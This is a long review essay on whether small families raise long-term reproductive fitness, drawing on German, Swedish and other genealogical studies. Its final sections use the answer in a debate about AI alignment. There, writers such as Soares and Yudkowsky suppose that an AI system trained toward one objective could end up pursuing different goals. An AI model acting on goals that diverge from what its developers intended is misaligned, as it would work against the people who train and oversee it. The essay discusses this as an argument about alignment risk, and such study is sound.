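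*Selection and Evolutionary Growth in pre-Industrial Germany* (Ohler, 2026) uses church records from Wittgenstein, two small principalities in western Germany. The family-size sample contained 10,323 couples who married between 1600 and 1850, and the records gave the husband's occupation for about half of them. On Ohler's scale of occupational status, couples with a score of 80, near the top, had about 0.8 more surviving children than couples with a score of 40, near the bottom. Job titles are a rough guide to a family's standing, so the true gap was probably larger. Ohler's adjusted estimates are about 1.5 and 2 children, depending on whether grandparents' status also affected family size directly.

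High-status families were larger mainly because the wives married younger, by 3.3 years in the top tenth. Their children were hardly more likely than others to survive, and about 30 percent of all children died before 15. Wealth in Wittgenstein evidently helped people marry and start a family early, as it did among Mace's herders.

To find out how long status lasted, Ohler compared men with their fathers and grandfathers. The link in recorded status was 0.304 across one generation and 0.192 across two. If errors in the records weaken both links by the same factor $\theta$, and families pass on a share $\lambda$ of their underlying advantage each generation, then

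$$\theta\lambda = 0.304, \qquad \theta\lambda^2 = 0.192, \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.192}{0.304} \approx 0.63$$

A family would therefore keep 63 percent of its advantage after one generation, 40 percent after two and 25 percent after three.

If the advantage fades at that rate, a line that starts half as large as another must begin with families about 29 percent larger ($2^{1-0.63}$ times as large) to catch up eventually. With the gap of 1.5 children, moving from average status to a score of 80 would add about 0.6 surviving children to an average of 3.6, or 17 percent. Moving from 40 to 80 would add more than 50 percent. Even if status caused the whole difference, a Wittgenstein couple who halved their family would have more descendants only if they moved their children most of the way from the bottom of society to the top.

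Ohler simulated two theories over 20 generations. One was Gregory Clark's proposal in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the rich had more surviving children, many of whom moved down the social scale and spread their parents' habits. In the simulation with the German figures, this process raised the population's average endowment, meaning the inherited advantages that determine income, by only 5 to 6 percent. For a 50 percent rise, families would typically have had to keep about 87 percent of their advantage each generation.

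Galor and Moav's theory did better in a simulation where Ohler gave a fifth of the first generation a preference for child quality. This share grew when, for instance, investing reduced parents' fertility by 10 percent and raised their children's endowment by 15 percent. But Ohler assumed both figures, and also that children always inherited the preference. Ohler argues that investing probably reduced births only a little, because couples show little sign of limiting births within marriage, and probably helped children a lot, because parents kept paying for apprenticeships. If so, the German evidence supports investing in children more than having fewer of them.

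### Genes, culture and inherited land

A preference can spread by natural selection only if parents tend to pass it on to their children. Galor and Moav cite studies of Danish twins in which genes accounted for slightly more than a quarter of the variation in family size. But people may have large families for many reasons, so this does not show that a willingness to have fewer children and educate them more is heritable. In Ohler's simulations, the preference could not spread if its heritability was too low. At moderate heritability, it spread only when the returns to investment were higher.

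Fecundity in Quebec was only weakly heritable. Galor and Klemp put the heritability of the time to first birth at 0.04, meaning genetic differences accounted for about 4 percent of its variation. Even if selection were so strong that the next generation's parents had waited 12 weeks longer than average (the gap between the typical wait and the best one), their children's average wait would rise by only about half a week (0.04 × 12).

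Selection may still have had enough time to spread a preference for child quality. Galor and Moav point to the nearly 10,000 years between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, during which the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. If parents who preferred quality had 10 percent more surviving children than other parents and always passed on their preference, they could grow from 1 percent of the population to half in 48 generations, or about 1,450 years. With a 1 percent advantage, it would take almost 14,000 years. Weak inheritance would slow the spread in either case.

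They also have to explain why selection had not made investing parents common much earlier. They argue that hunter-gatherers shared food and childcare, so parents who wanted to invest more in their own children gained little until farming made the nuclear family more important. They concede that a gradual rise in investment before industrialization is hard to confirm with historical data, and offer the growth of Europe's universities as anecdotal support.

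Culture could spread the same behaviour much faster, because children learn from parents and neighbours. Brown University's *New theory explains economic growth in terms of evolutionary biology* (2002) described the trait as a "genetic predisposition", but Galor and Moav say their theory works equally well with social transmission. The genealogies cannot distinguish genetic from cultural transmission, since the same parents usually pass on both genes and habits.

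Inherited property is another explanation. The model assumes that nobody owns land, so parents can pass on only education and preferences. But a farmer's son might have had a large family because he inherited the farm, whether or not he shared his father's views on schooling. Ohler's estimate of 0.63 combines everything that families pass on, including property and connections. It shows that advantages lasted for several generations, but not that a preference for quality caused them.

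### From limited incomes to chosen families

If the Quebec result holds, slight restraint in childbearing could raise long-term fitness in a society where upbringing strongly affected whether and when a child could marry. The German records support the broader idea that resources determined how many children people could raise. In both places, the families that succeeded in the long run were large by modern standards.

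Contraception has since weakened the link between how many children a couple could have and how many they do have. A 2026 review, *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argues that birth control practically ended natural selection on fecundity, because the number of children now depends mainly on couples' economic calculations. A healthy settler's daughter who married young would probably have had many children whether or not she planned to, but a Swedish graduate's good salary leads to more children only if she decides to have them.

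## Counting the descendants of small and large modern families

Researchers can test the adaptive hypothesis directly by counting the grandchildren and later descendants of parents with few children and of parents with many.

### Albuquerque men, army officers and royal families

In one of the first tests, *Fertility and Fitness among Albuquerque Men* (1995), Kaplan and three co-authors found that men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who had small families did not end up with more grandchildren than other men. Goodman and colleagues, summarizing this and similar studies, report that parents with fewer children had better-educated or richer ones, but that these children were no more likely to survive and had no more children of their own. A man with four children would therefore have about twice as many grandchildren as a man with two.

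Mueller (2001), in *Is There a Stabilizing Selection Around Average Fertility in Modern Human Populations?*, tested the idea that an intermediate number of children leaves the most descendants. The data covered two generations of families of American officers from West Point's class of 1950, retired American non-commissioned officers, and physicians in western and eastern Germany, and four generations of European royalty born between 1790 and 1939. Mueller used fitness measures with and without an allowance for chance. The people with the most children in the first generation had the greatest long-term reproductive success, and the gain from each additional child did not shrink as families got larger.

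Royal families are an interesting case because they had property and status to pass on, and Mueller followed them long enough to see whether small, privileged families eventually had as many descendants as larger ones. But they are very unusual, because their marriages followed political and religious rules and few other families could pass on such a secure position.

In 2010, Kaptijn and others studied whether Dutch parents who had few children raised those children's "mate value", or attractiveness as partners. They used measures of social status to compare the effects on sons and daughters. Goodman and colleagues list this study among those in which small families improved the children's education or wealth but not their survival or fertility.

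These tests agree, but most followed families only to the grandchildren, and their samples were far from typical. Kaplan's team found its men at service stations, and Mueller's officers and physicians had all succeeded in demanding careers. A better test would follow a whole population for longer.

### Four generations from a Swedish hospital

Goodman and colleagues studied the babies born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The hospital delivered about three-quarters of the babies in the city and half of those in the surrounding countryside. They excluded people they could not trace and people who emigrated for good, which left a cohort of 13,672. They followed 96 percent of this cohort, and all their registered descendants, to 2009. The cohort was more urban than Sweden as a whole, but its infant mortality and fertility were typical of the country.

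The records let Goodman and colleagues study two generations' decisions about family size. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort members had 1.7. The researchers could ask whether people from smaller families did better and had more children, and whether cohort members who had fewer children left more descendants in the long run.

The researchers took the size of the parents' family from the 1930 census or, for almost half the cohort, from the mother's hospital records. Some parents must have had more children later, but the results were the same when the researchers used only the cohort members whose parents' family size they were most sure of.

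People from small families were much more likely to go to university, and some of this advantage reached their grandchildren.

| Children in the parents' family | Cohort members who entered university | Their children | Their grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| 3–4 | 12.9% | 36.9% | 40.7% |
| 5–6 | 9.9% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| 7 or more | 4.0% | 27.9% | 37.8% |

The differences remained after adjusting for the parents' socioeconomic position, the mother's age and marital status, the baby's weight, and other factors. Cohort members from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Two generations later, the gap in marks was still about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the gap in income was too small to distinguish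 from zero.

Stopping at two children could improve those children's prospects somewhat, but the parents' occupation mattered far more. Among cohort members whose parents had professional or similar jobs, 49 percent entered university, compared with 6 percent of those whose parents did unskilled manual work. The benefits of a small family were largest when the parents were already well placed.

These figures are correlations. Studies that use twins and the sex mix of siblings suggest that an extra child has little or no effect on schooling in rich countries, so part of the Uppsala advantage probably comes from other differences between parents with small and large families. In *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, Collins notes that the study did not separate parental investment from genes and inherited resources, and suspects that genes and resources mattered more. If Collins is right,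 parents gained even less by limiting their families than the table suggests.

### Survival, marriage and births

Whatever caused the advantage in education, it did not lead to larger families.

| Children in the parents' family | Cohort members who survived to 16 | Survivors who married by 40 | Children per cohort member | Children per person in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 90.4% | 91.1% | 1.65 | 1.78 |
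| 3–4 | 90.6% | 91.7% | 1.68 | 1.84 |
| 5–6 | 89.2% | 91.0% | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 7 or more | 87.1% | 90.7% | 1.65 | 1.86 |

Cohort members from large families were more likely to die in childhood, the kind of trade-off biologists look for. But those who survived had slightly more children, so the average number of children per cohort member was about the same for every family size. In the next two generations, around 99 percent of children survived, and the size of the original family made almost no difference.

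Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of how many descendants the cohort's parents had. A couple with two children would have had about 2 × 1.65 × 1.78 = 6 great-grandchildren, and a couple with four about 4 × 1.68 × 1.84 = 12. To match the larger family, members of the smaller one would have needed about 40 percent more children each than members of the larger one in both generations, but they had 2 to 3 percent fewer.

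The pattern differed between sons and daughters. Men from families of seven or more had 1.53 children on average and men from families of one or two had 1.64, but the gap was not statistically significant after adjustment. Women from the larger families had more children than women from the smaller ones, 1.79 compared with 1.67, and this gap was significant. A small family may have helped sons a little, as it does where brothers compete for an inheritance, but any such gain was tiny compared with the number of sons the parents had given up.

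### Estimating fitness in 2009

When the records ended in 2009, the surviving cohort members were at least 80. Nearly all their grandchildren had been born, but most of their great-grandchildren were still under 16. Counting great-grandchildren at that point would have favoured families that had children early, even if the others eventually had just as many.

Goodman and colleagues therefore measured long-term fitness in the same way as for Ingrid's family, by combining each living descendant's expected future births with relatedness. They estimated future births by assuming that Swedish birth and death rates would stay at their 2009 levels.

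Take a descendant who is a childless woman of 39. There were 8,701 such women in Sweden, and they had 624 births during the year, so her chance of having a child in that year was 624 / 8,701, or about 7.2 percent. Her chance of surviving the year was 99.93 percent. At 40 she therefore has a 7.2 percent chance of being alive with one child and a 92.7 percent chance of being alive with none. The researchers repeated this step for every year up to 75, using different birth rates for people with different numbers of children. Her reproductive value is the sum

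$$v = \sum_{a}\sum_{k} P(a,k)\,b(a,k)$$

where $P(a,k)$ is the probability that she is alive at age $a$ with $k$ children, and $b(a,k)$ is the chance that a woman in that position has a birth within the year.

The estimate rose almost linearly with the number of children a cohort member had, with a correlation of 0.84. Its correlation with the number of grandchildren was higher, at 0.97, and its correlation with the number of great-grandchildren was lower, at 0.73, because that generation was incomplete. The estimate kept rising without levelling off, even among people with the largest families, so the number of children that maximized fitness was far above the average of 1.7, or 2.3 among those who had any.

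### What the straight line adds

The correlation of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because the fitness estimate depends partly on the number of children. People with more children usually have more grandchildren simply because there are more people to produce them. More than a quarter of the cohort had no children and therefore an estimated fitness of zero, which strengthens the correlation further.

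The shape of the relationship is more informative. If each of a person's $n$ children contributes $w(n)$ to that person's fitness, the total is

$$F(n) = n\,w(n)$$

When $w$ is the same in families of every size, the total rises in a straight line with the number of children. If $w$ is 0.6 for an only child and falls by 0.1 with each additional child, the totals for one to five children are 0.6, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0, so parents do best with three or four. If most people had fewer than that, the correlation would still be positive, but the line would bend. The line did not bend in Uppsala, so an additional child apparently did not noticeably reduce what the others contributed.

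Gillespie and colleagues found that among landless women in pre-industrial Finland, each further birth lowered the number of grandchildren per birth. Counting descendants can therefore reveal a biological trade-off where there is one. The trade-off seems to have weakened or disappeared in modern Sweden, just when parents began to have very small families.

### Higher status and later births

Parents' status increased fitness slightly. Cohort members whose parents did unskilled manual work had an estimated fitness 0.10 standard deviations lower than those from professional families. Most of the difference was among men. Sons of professional parents had 1.92 children on average and sons of unskilled workers had 1.52, largely because more of the unskilled workers' sons had no children. Goodman and colleagues also found that high status raised the number of children most for people from small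 families.

The Uppsala finding that comes closest to supporting the adaptive hypothesis is that professional parents' sons had 26 percent more children than unskilled workers' sons. If that advantage had lasted for three generations, it would have been enough to make up for halving a family. But it was gone by the next generation, when the descendants of professional parents had 1.80 children each and those of unskilled workers had 1.84. An unskilled couple also could not have given their sons a professional background just by having fewer children.

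Richer lineages also had children later. Cohort members from high-status families had their first child at an average age of 27.2, compared with 25.8 for those from low-status families. The gap was 1.6 years in the next generation and 0.6 in the one after that. As a result, low-status families had more great-grandchildren by 2009, although the two groups had similar numbers of grandchildren.

Longer generations are a disadvantage in a growing population, as Collins notes, but not in a shrinking one. The Swedish elite's longer generations are therefore not clear evidence that it had low fitness.

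### Could the small families still catch up?

In some models, a small family needs many more than four generations to overtake a larger one, so a defender of the adaptive hypothesis could object that four are too few. But in those models the smaller family catches up gradually, because its members have more children or are more likely to survive. The descendants of small families in Uppsala had neither advantage in either completed generation, and their lead over the largest families in university entry fell from 10.8 percentage points to 3.6. To catch up later, they would have to gain more children from a small educational advantage than they had from a larger one.

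The fitness estimate cannot fully answer this objection, because it bases reproductive value only on a descendant's age, sex and number of children. If a rich 25-year-old was going to have more children than a poor one, the estimate would miss it. However, the counts of children in the completed generations do not depend on this assumption, and they give no reason to expect such a difference.

Evidence over longer periods comes from *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, a 2023 study of the Swiss canton of Glarus. It estimated how much people contributed genetically to the population about ten generations, or 321 years, later. Their number of children explained 28 percent of the variation in this contribution, and their number of grandchildren explained 57 percent. People with more children tended to contribute more, but the number of children was a poor guide to any one person's long-term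 success. Among Icelanders born between 1700 and 1920, the correlation between numbers of children and grandchildren was 0.63, according to *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland*.

These long records mostly cover people who lived before modern contraception, so we can't use them to predict how two-child families will fare over the next three centuries. But they make it less likely that families' fitness rankings usually reverse after the first few generations.

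Another objection is that the study could not test whether high-status families are better at surviving a disaster, because Sweden had no famine or war on its own territory while Goodman and colleagues were following the cohort. Childhood deaths are a weak substitute. About one in ten cohort members died before 16, but the survival rate was only about 3 percent higher among children of professional parents than among children of unskilled workers, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. A line half as large as another would need to be twice as likely to survive a disaster to make up the difference. Status might matter that much in a famine, but there is no sign of it in the Uppsala data.

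Sweden's welfare state may also have reduced the benefits of a small family by paying for schools and health care. Goodman and colleagues expect the effects on education and income to be larger in less equal countries. Larger effects would support the adaptive hypothesis only if the extra income also led to more children. The Albuquerque men and Mueller's American officers lived in a country with much less public support, and their small families did not leave more descendants either. The Uppsala cohort was born before most of the Swedish welfare state existed.

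A more serious weakness is that family size was not randomly assigned. As in the studies of pre-industrial families, parents' better health, or a liking for large families that children learned from them, could hide a real disadvantage of having many siblings.

But the hidden disadvantage of having more siblings would have to be very large for low fertility to be adaptive. For two children to be better than four within the completed generations, growing up in the smaller family would have to raise fertility by about 40 percent in each of two successive generations, and some other difference between the families would have to cancel this effect almost exactly. A smaller disadvantage could make the best number of children lower than the straight line implies, without bringing it down to one or two.

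### Family lines that ended

Researchers have extended these methods to other parts of Sweden since 2012. Kolk and Hällsten (2017), in *Demographic and Educational Success of Lineages in Northern Sweden*, treated the number of a person's great-grandchildren and the proportion of them with higher education as separate kinds of success. A study that starts with the ancestors includes people whose lines died out, whom a study tracing back from today's graduates would miss.

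Kolk and Skirbekk (2022) traced the descendants of 5,850 men and women born between 1885 and 1899 in the Skellefteå region of northern Sweden, and found that 48 percent had no living great-grandchildren by 2007. People who had few children were the most likely to have no living great-grandchildren. In *Fading family lines*, a working paper on the same subject, they report that people in both high-status and low-status occupations were more likely than others to leave no descendants. Almost every line that reached the third generation also reached the fourth.

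These findings count against the idea that small, prosperous families make up for having fewer children by being less likely to die out. Having several children protects a line. If each child independently has a 30 percent chance of leaving no descendants, a parent with one child has a 30 percent chance of their line ending. With two children the chance is 9 percent, and with four it is less than 1 percent. A parent with one child would need to reduce that child's risk from 30 percent to 9 percent to match a parent with two.

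A more recent Swedish study goes further back. *Today's Traces of the Highly (Dis)Advantaged in 1880*, which Dalman, Engzell and colleagues (2025) presented at a conference in July 2025, examines the descendants of rich and poor people who were alive in 1880. They point out that researchers should measure the number and success of descendants together, because some ancestors may have both more descendants and more successful ones.

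The link between education and fertility has also changed since the Uppsala cohort had its children. Wittemann (2023), in *The role of fertility in the development of educational distribution in Sweden*, finds that the difference in fertility between more and less educated Swedes is now negligible, and that the next generation's education depends mainly on how effectively educated parents pass on their advantage. This fits the Uppsala results, in which families passed on status for several generations but did not have more children as a result.

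### The case against calling modern fertility maladaptive

Stulp and Barrett (2016), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, argue against "simplistic claims" that people in rich countries behave maladaptively. Critics of evolutionary approaches have often pointed out that wealth and fertility no longer go together. Stulp and Barrett reply that surveys taken at a single time cannot establish how the two are connected, partly because wealth takes so many forms. A couple in their thirties may have a high income, a large mortgage and no savings, and it is not obvious whether to call them rich. Most studies that followed people over time found that wealth increased fertility.

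Stulp and Barrett also emphasize economic insecurity and social influences on people's decisions, but they accept that fertility seems to be below the level that would maximize fitness. Their argument is a good reply to Vining's inference from the low fertility of the rich, but it does not challenge the comparison of small and large families in Uppsala.

Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, criticize evolutionary psychologists who assume, without measuring fertility, that modern behaviour is mismatched to modern conditions. They argue that when a new environment changes people's behaviour, the new behaviour is maladaptive only if it lowers their fitness. They accept the Uppsala study as evidence that limiting fertility reduced fitness in the long term.

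They also warn against assuming that all modern families make decisions in the same way. Ethnographic studies suggest that poorer parents often have a child when circumstances are good for the moment, while richer and better-educated couples wait until they feel they can afford one. Among British women born in the 1960s, the most educated typically had their first child seven years later than the least educated and had about half a child fewer. Waiting for security may be a sensible rule where security comes early in life, but it leads to fewer descendants where education and careers delay security into a woman's thirties.

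*Is Fertility After the Demographic Transition Maladaptive?* (2018) extends the defence by arguing that fitness is always relative to other people's, so someone can have a small family and still maximize their share of the next generation's genes. It also argues that researchers should study men separately, because high status affects men's fertility differently from women's. The Uppsala figures for men support that second point.

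Its argument about relative fitness is correct but incomplete. In a society where people average 1.5 children, someone with two has more than the average share of the next generation. But the same person would have an even larger share with three, unless the third child reduced the number of descendants that the other two left. An above-average share therefore does not show that two is the best number, and Goodman and colleagues found no sign of the reduction that would make it so.

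### If larger families keep leaving more descendants

Stulp and colleagues argue that natural selection acts through differences in the number of births as well as in survival. They are replying to the broadcaster David Attenborough, who has said that humans stopped natural selection once they could rear 90 to 95 percent of their babies. If people with larger families leave more descendants, and their children take after them even slightly, more people in each generation will be inclined to have large families. Under the adaptive hypothesis, people who limit their families would instead gradually become more common.

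*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) built this kind of selection into population forecasts. The United Nations assumed that fertility in countries that had completed the demographic transition would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page expect it to rise instead, because children from larger families make up a growing proportion of the population and partly share their parents' tendency to have more children.

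Their model relies on the breeder's equation, which is described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* along with a warning about the model's strong assumptions. It can be written as

$$R = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is the difference between the average of the population and the average of its parents, counting each parent once for every child, $h^2$ is the heritability and $R$ is the change from one generation to the next.

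If five couples have one child each and another five have three each, the average is two children per couple. But 15 of the 20 children grow up in three-child families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children, and $S$ is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. With a heritability of 0.2, the next generation would average 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 more children, or 2.1. If fertility rose by 0.1 each generation, a country with a fertility rate of 1.5 would take six generations, or about 180 years, to reach 2.1.

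Changes in culture and the economy can easily overwhelm selection this slow. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a return to above-replacement levels. In 2023, fertility was still below replacement in nearly every rich country. Selection may still have been at work, since fertility might have been even lower without it. A rise or fall in fertility over a decade or two is therefore poor evidence about whether low fertility is adaptive.

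The heritability of fertility also varies with circumstances. Lynch found that in Iceland it was higher in decades when people had fewer children. This may be because personal preferences matter more when people can choose their family size. Yet over the whole period from 1700 to 1919, the number of children people had was unrelated to the number their parents had. Forecasts that assume constant heritability are therefore risky.

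*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* raises two further objections. Fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, and in some populations even these groups are below replacement. Children also do not always stay in their parents' group. For example, a high-fertility group might have 1.2 children per person and everyone else 0.7, where one child per person keeps the population steady. If 70 percent of the high-fertility group's children stay in it, only 84 of the 120 children born to every 100 members remain. Even if 10 percent of everyone else's children join, the whole population eventually shrinks by about 7 percent a generation. If 95 percent of the high-fertility group's children stayed instead of 70, the population would eventually grow by about 15 percent a generation.

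## Does the adaptive argument clear human drives of failing their objective?

If couples who limit their families leave fewer descendants, as the Uppsala records suggest, people's desires no longer lead them to do what natural selection favoured. Some writers on AI alignment use this as a warning, comparing natural selection to the process that trains an AI system, and human desires to the goals the system might end up with. The adaptive hypothesis, if true, would weaken their example.

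### Small families as a warning about AI

Nate Soares, of the AI risk research group the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people do not try to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness (their own reproduction plus the help they give to relatives' reproduction) and regularly trade it for other things they value. He hopes this is uncontroversial, but expects more disagreement with his next claim, that if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

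Soares's evidence is a series of imaginary offers. In one, you lose your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and get a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. In another, you die, and something made from your atoms devotes itself to spreading your genes. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept both, but he expects most people to refuse.

Soares explains this by the order in which human abilities evolved, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of this debate. Our ancestors could not work out which actions would spread their genes, so selection favoured motives that spread them anyway, such as hunger and lust. When people later became able to reason about genes, they kept the old motives and used their intelligence to satisfy them, for instance by inventing condoms. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay by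 Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines beings who care only about fitness. They would never use birth control and would eat because they had concluded that reproduction required food.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that many people want children, but point out that people compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. They add that sperm banks have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants could have had thousands of children but did not try to.

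Sperm donation is harder than this suggests. In the discussion of Soares's post, Martin Randall reported that banks accept only 1 to 10 percent of applicants, and that their rules make it hard to look for a partner at the same time. He still thought the lack of interest in donating counted against the idea that men maximize fitness. Suppose a bank accepts 5 percent of applicants and a successful donor has ten children. Applying would then add half a child on average, which is a large gain for a man who would otherwise have two.

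Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness and lives longer, with no change in personality. They expect many parents would be thrilled, and almost everyone would use the treatment once it was cheap and reliable. If Ingrid's three grandchildren had it, their genetic relatedness to her would fall to zero, and so would the long-term fitness of about 1.2 that they gave her, but she would probably be delighted that they were healthy.

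This is a prediction about how parents would react, and it is a clear case only if the new machinery does not preserve the information in the old genes. Soares also asks whether parents would object if their children moved from biological bodies to silicon. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who disagreed with him, answered that she would accept silicon as long as it continued her genome's line of information. Past selection does not settle whether a silicon copy of that information should count as fitness, because until now only DNA and similar molecules have carried it.

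### Fewer children as a way to have more descendants

Tekofsky replied to Soares that she knew people, most of them women, who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind. By quality she meant the children's fitness and how well they would live. She argued that quality trades off against quantity. For example, a woman may wait for a fitter partner and lose some of her fertile years, or put off having children until she is healthier or better off.

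To show that people with small families are still serving the outer objective, this reply needs three premises:

1. Parents who have fewer children do more for each of them.
2. This brings the parents enough additional descendants to make up for the births they gave up.
3. Parents limit their families because of that gain, and would have more children if it disappeared.

The three claims about low fertility differ on these premises.

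| Premise | Economists' claim | Mismatch hypothesis | Adaptive hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of fewer children do more for each | Yes | Yes, in Kaplan's version | Yes |
| They gain descendants by doing so | No position | No | Yes |
| They would have more children if the gain disappeared | No position | No | No position |

The economists' claim is about utility, so it supports neither side. The mismatch hypothesis supports Soares, since it holds that parents keep investing in a few children after doing so has stopped raising their fitness. Kaplan, whose theory explains in most detail why parents invest so much, accepts the mismatch hypothesis.

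Only the adaptive hypothesis could support Tekofsky's argument. When one commenter said that society invests far more in child quality than fitness would justify, she replied that children from bad homes seem less likely to become parents. This may be true, but parents can have more than two children without giving them a bad home. Rob Bensinger asked her whether happier and wealthier children go on to have more children. She called this a good point, agreed that poorer parents tend to have more children, and suggested that richer parents might be overestimating how much quality adds to their fitness.

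Her other suggestion was that rich parents are buying a kind of lottery ticket. Some Dutch families have stayed rich since the seventeenth century, so one very successful child might found a line that lasts for centuries. Suppose that stopping at two children instead of four gives each child a 1 percent chance of founding such a line, which then leaves $M$ times as many descendants as an ordinary one. The smaller family breaks even when

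$$2(0.99 + 0.01M) = 4, \qquad M = 101$$

With a 10 percent chance, $M$ would still have to be 11. A lasting fortune is enough only if the heirs also have far more descendants than other people. Even among European royalty, Mueller found that those with the most children had the greatest long-term reproductive success.

### If the payoff changed

If the adaptive hypothesis were true, low birth rates would not show that people were failing to maximize fitness, but we still would not know what people would do if small families stopped increasing fitness. Ingrid, for instance, stopped at two children because she wanted her daughters to have good lives, and she would have made the same choice regardless of how many children graduates went on to have.

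Bensinger proposed looking for situations where children's welfare and their fertility conflict. Suppose a couple's two daughters would have two children each if they were raised to be contented, but three each if they were neglected. Neglect would give the couple six grandchildren instead of four. Parents who cared only about fitness would choose neglect without hesitation, so parents who are revolted by the idea must care about something besides fitness.

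People can only respond to benefits they know about. The Uppsala couples could not foresee how many great-grandchildren they would have, so their small families do not prove that they cared little about descendants. A better test would involve people who knew how to have many more children and could easily do so.

Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to treat patients come close to maximizing their fitness. Tekofsky mentioned one of them in *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a longer essay defending her view. The writer Gwern replied that none of the doctors he had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring. With the few million dollars such doctors accumulate, they could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies or bribed colleagues to use their sperm. Fear of discovery might explain why they did not bribe colleagues, but surrogacy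 is legal in parts of the United States.

Tekofsky credited this reply with helping to change her mind, and added a note to the essay withdrawing its main claim. She had been calling people optimizers in the everyday sense, in which a student can optimize for grades and still spend one evening a week with a partner. In the stricter sense, an optimizer takes whichever option produces the most of its target, whatever else it gives up. Another commenter thought the important feature was a continual, inventive search for new ways to get more of the target. Parents search like this for dangers to their children, but hardly anyone does it for ways to spread their genes.

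Other parts of the exchange suggest that people pursue proxies. Tekofsky had proposed that most people would take a pill that made healthy food delicious. One reader said he would take it to lose weight, feel better and live longer, and that having more children had not crossed his mind. Since the pill would improve both his life and his reproductive fitness, taking it would not show which he cared about.

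Tekofsky also described feeling, from her first pregnancy onwards, part of an organism made up of several generations. A commenter answered that someone who cared about fitness would already have felt that way about her cousins, who shared an eighth of her genes by descent, and less strongly about their children. A feeling that began with pregnancy looked more like a mother's attachment to her child. That attachment evolved because it raised fitness, but the mother loves the child for its own sake.

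### Acting on drives instead of aiming at fitness

A common reply to Soares is that natural selection never required anyone to aim at fitness. A bird feeds its chicks in response to their open mouths and raises them successfully without knowing anything about genes. Since the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have likewise described human behaviour as the product of many separate mechanisms for tasks such as finding food, choosing mates and looking after children.

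This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people have failed merely because they don't care about their genes. If Ingrid's love for her daughters reliably led her to leave as many descendants as she could, it would not matter whether she was thinking about her genes. But Soares and Yudkowsky also consider what happens when circumstances change. A bird that responds to open mouths will feed a cuckoo, and a couple who want to give their children every advantage may stop at one. The reply therefore supports their main point that selecting for an outcome can produce creatures that pursue something else.

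Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in the discussion of Soares's post that selection could not have produced people who aimed at fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to value. James Payor disagreed, saying that they probably had some sense of how many descendants they had or how powerful their family was. Grandchildren are easy to count, and a strong desire for as many as possible would be much closer to aiming at fitness than a desire for sex is.

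The desire for social status may show that selection can make people want something fairly abstract. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre points out that the signs of status vary enormously between cultures, yet people recognize them and plan for decades to acquire them. They even seek prestige on internet forums whose members never meet. Sexual attraction depends much more on specific features. Tyre notes that a man who is attracted to a woman does not usually stop being attracted when he learns that she is infertile.

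Tyre later called this post badly written and clarified that evolution had not succeeded in aligning people with fitness. His point was only that the failure cannot be explained by an inability to evolve desires for anything more abstract than sweetness or a pretty face.

The example has problems of its own. Tyre himself wondered whether we call something "status" because people still pursue it, in which case they could hardly fail to pursue status. Another commenter thought that people have a collection of loosely related motives, and that nobody had defined status precisely enough to check whether those motives aim at it. Byrnes suggested that people mainly enjoy thinking that someone they like or admire feels good about them. If so, they might one day get the same satisfaction from digital companions that flatter them, and lose interest in status.

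Even if Tyre is right about status, his example does not support the adaptive hypothesis. In Kaplan's theory, the pursuit of wealth and status is a main reason people have fewer children than would maximize their fitness.

### Whether fitness was ever the objective

Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not selection's goal. In his example, someone who breeds pale moths starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

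| | Copies before breeding | Copies after breeding | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale variant | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark variant | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The last column gives each variant's fitness. It shows how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but the breeder was choosing a colour and may never have thought about fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this view more generally. It concludes that fitness, under each of the four definitions it examines, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution does not need the word.

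Selection favoured dark moths in England when soot blackened their resting places, and pale ones again when the air became cleaner. Sotala thinks that human ancestors likewise evolved many desires under changing conditions, including desires for sex, for children and for the survival of those children. People still have these desires, and the balance between them depends on circumstances, as it always has.

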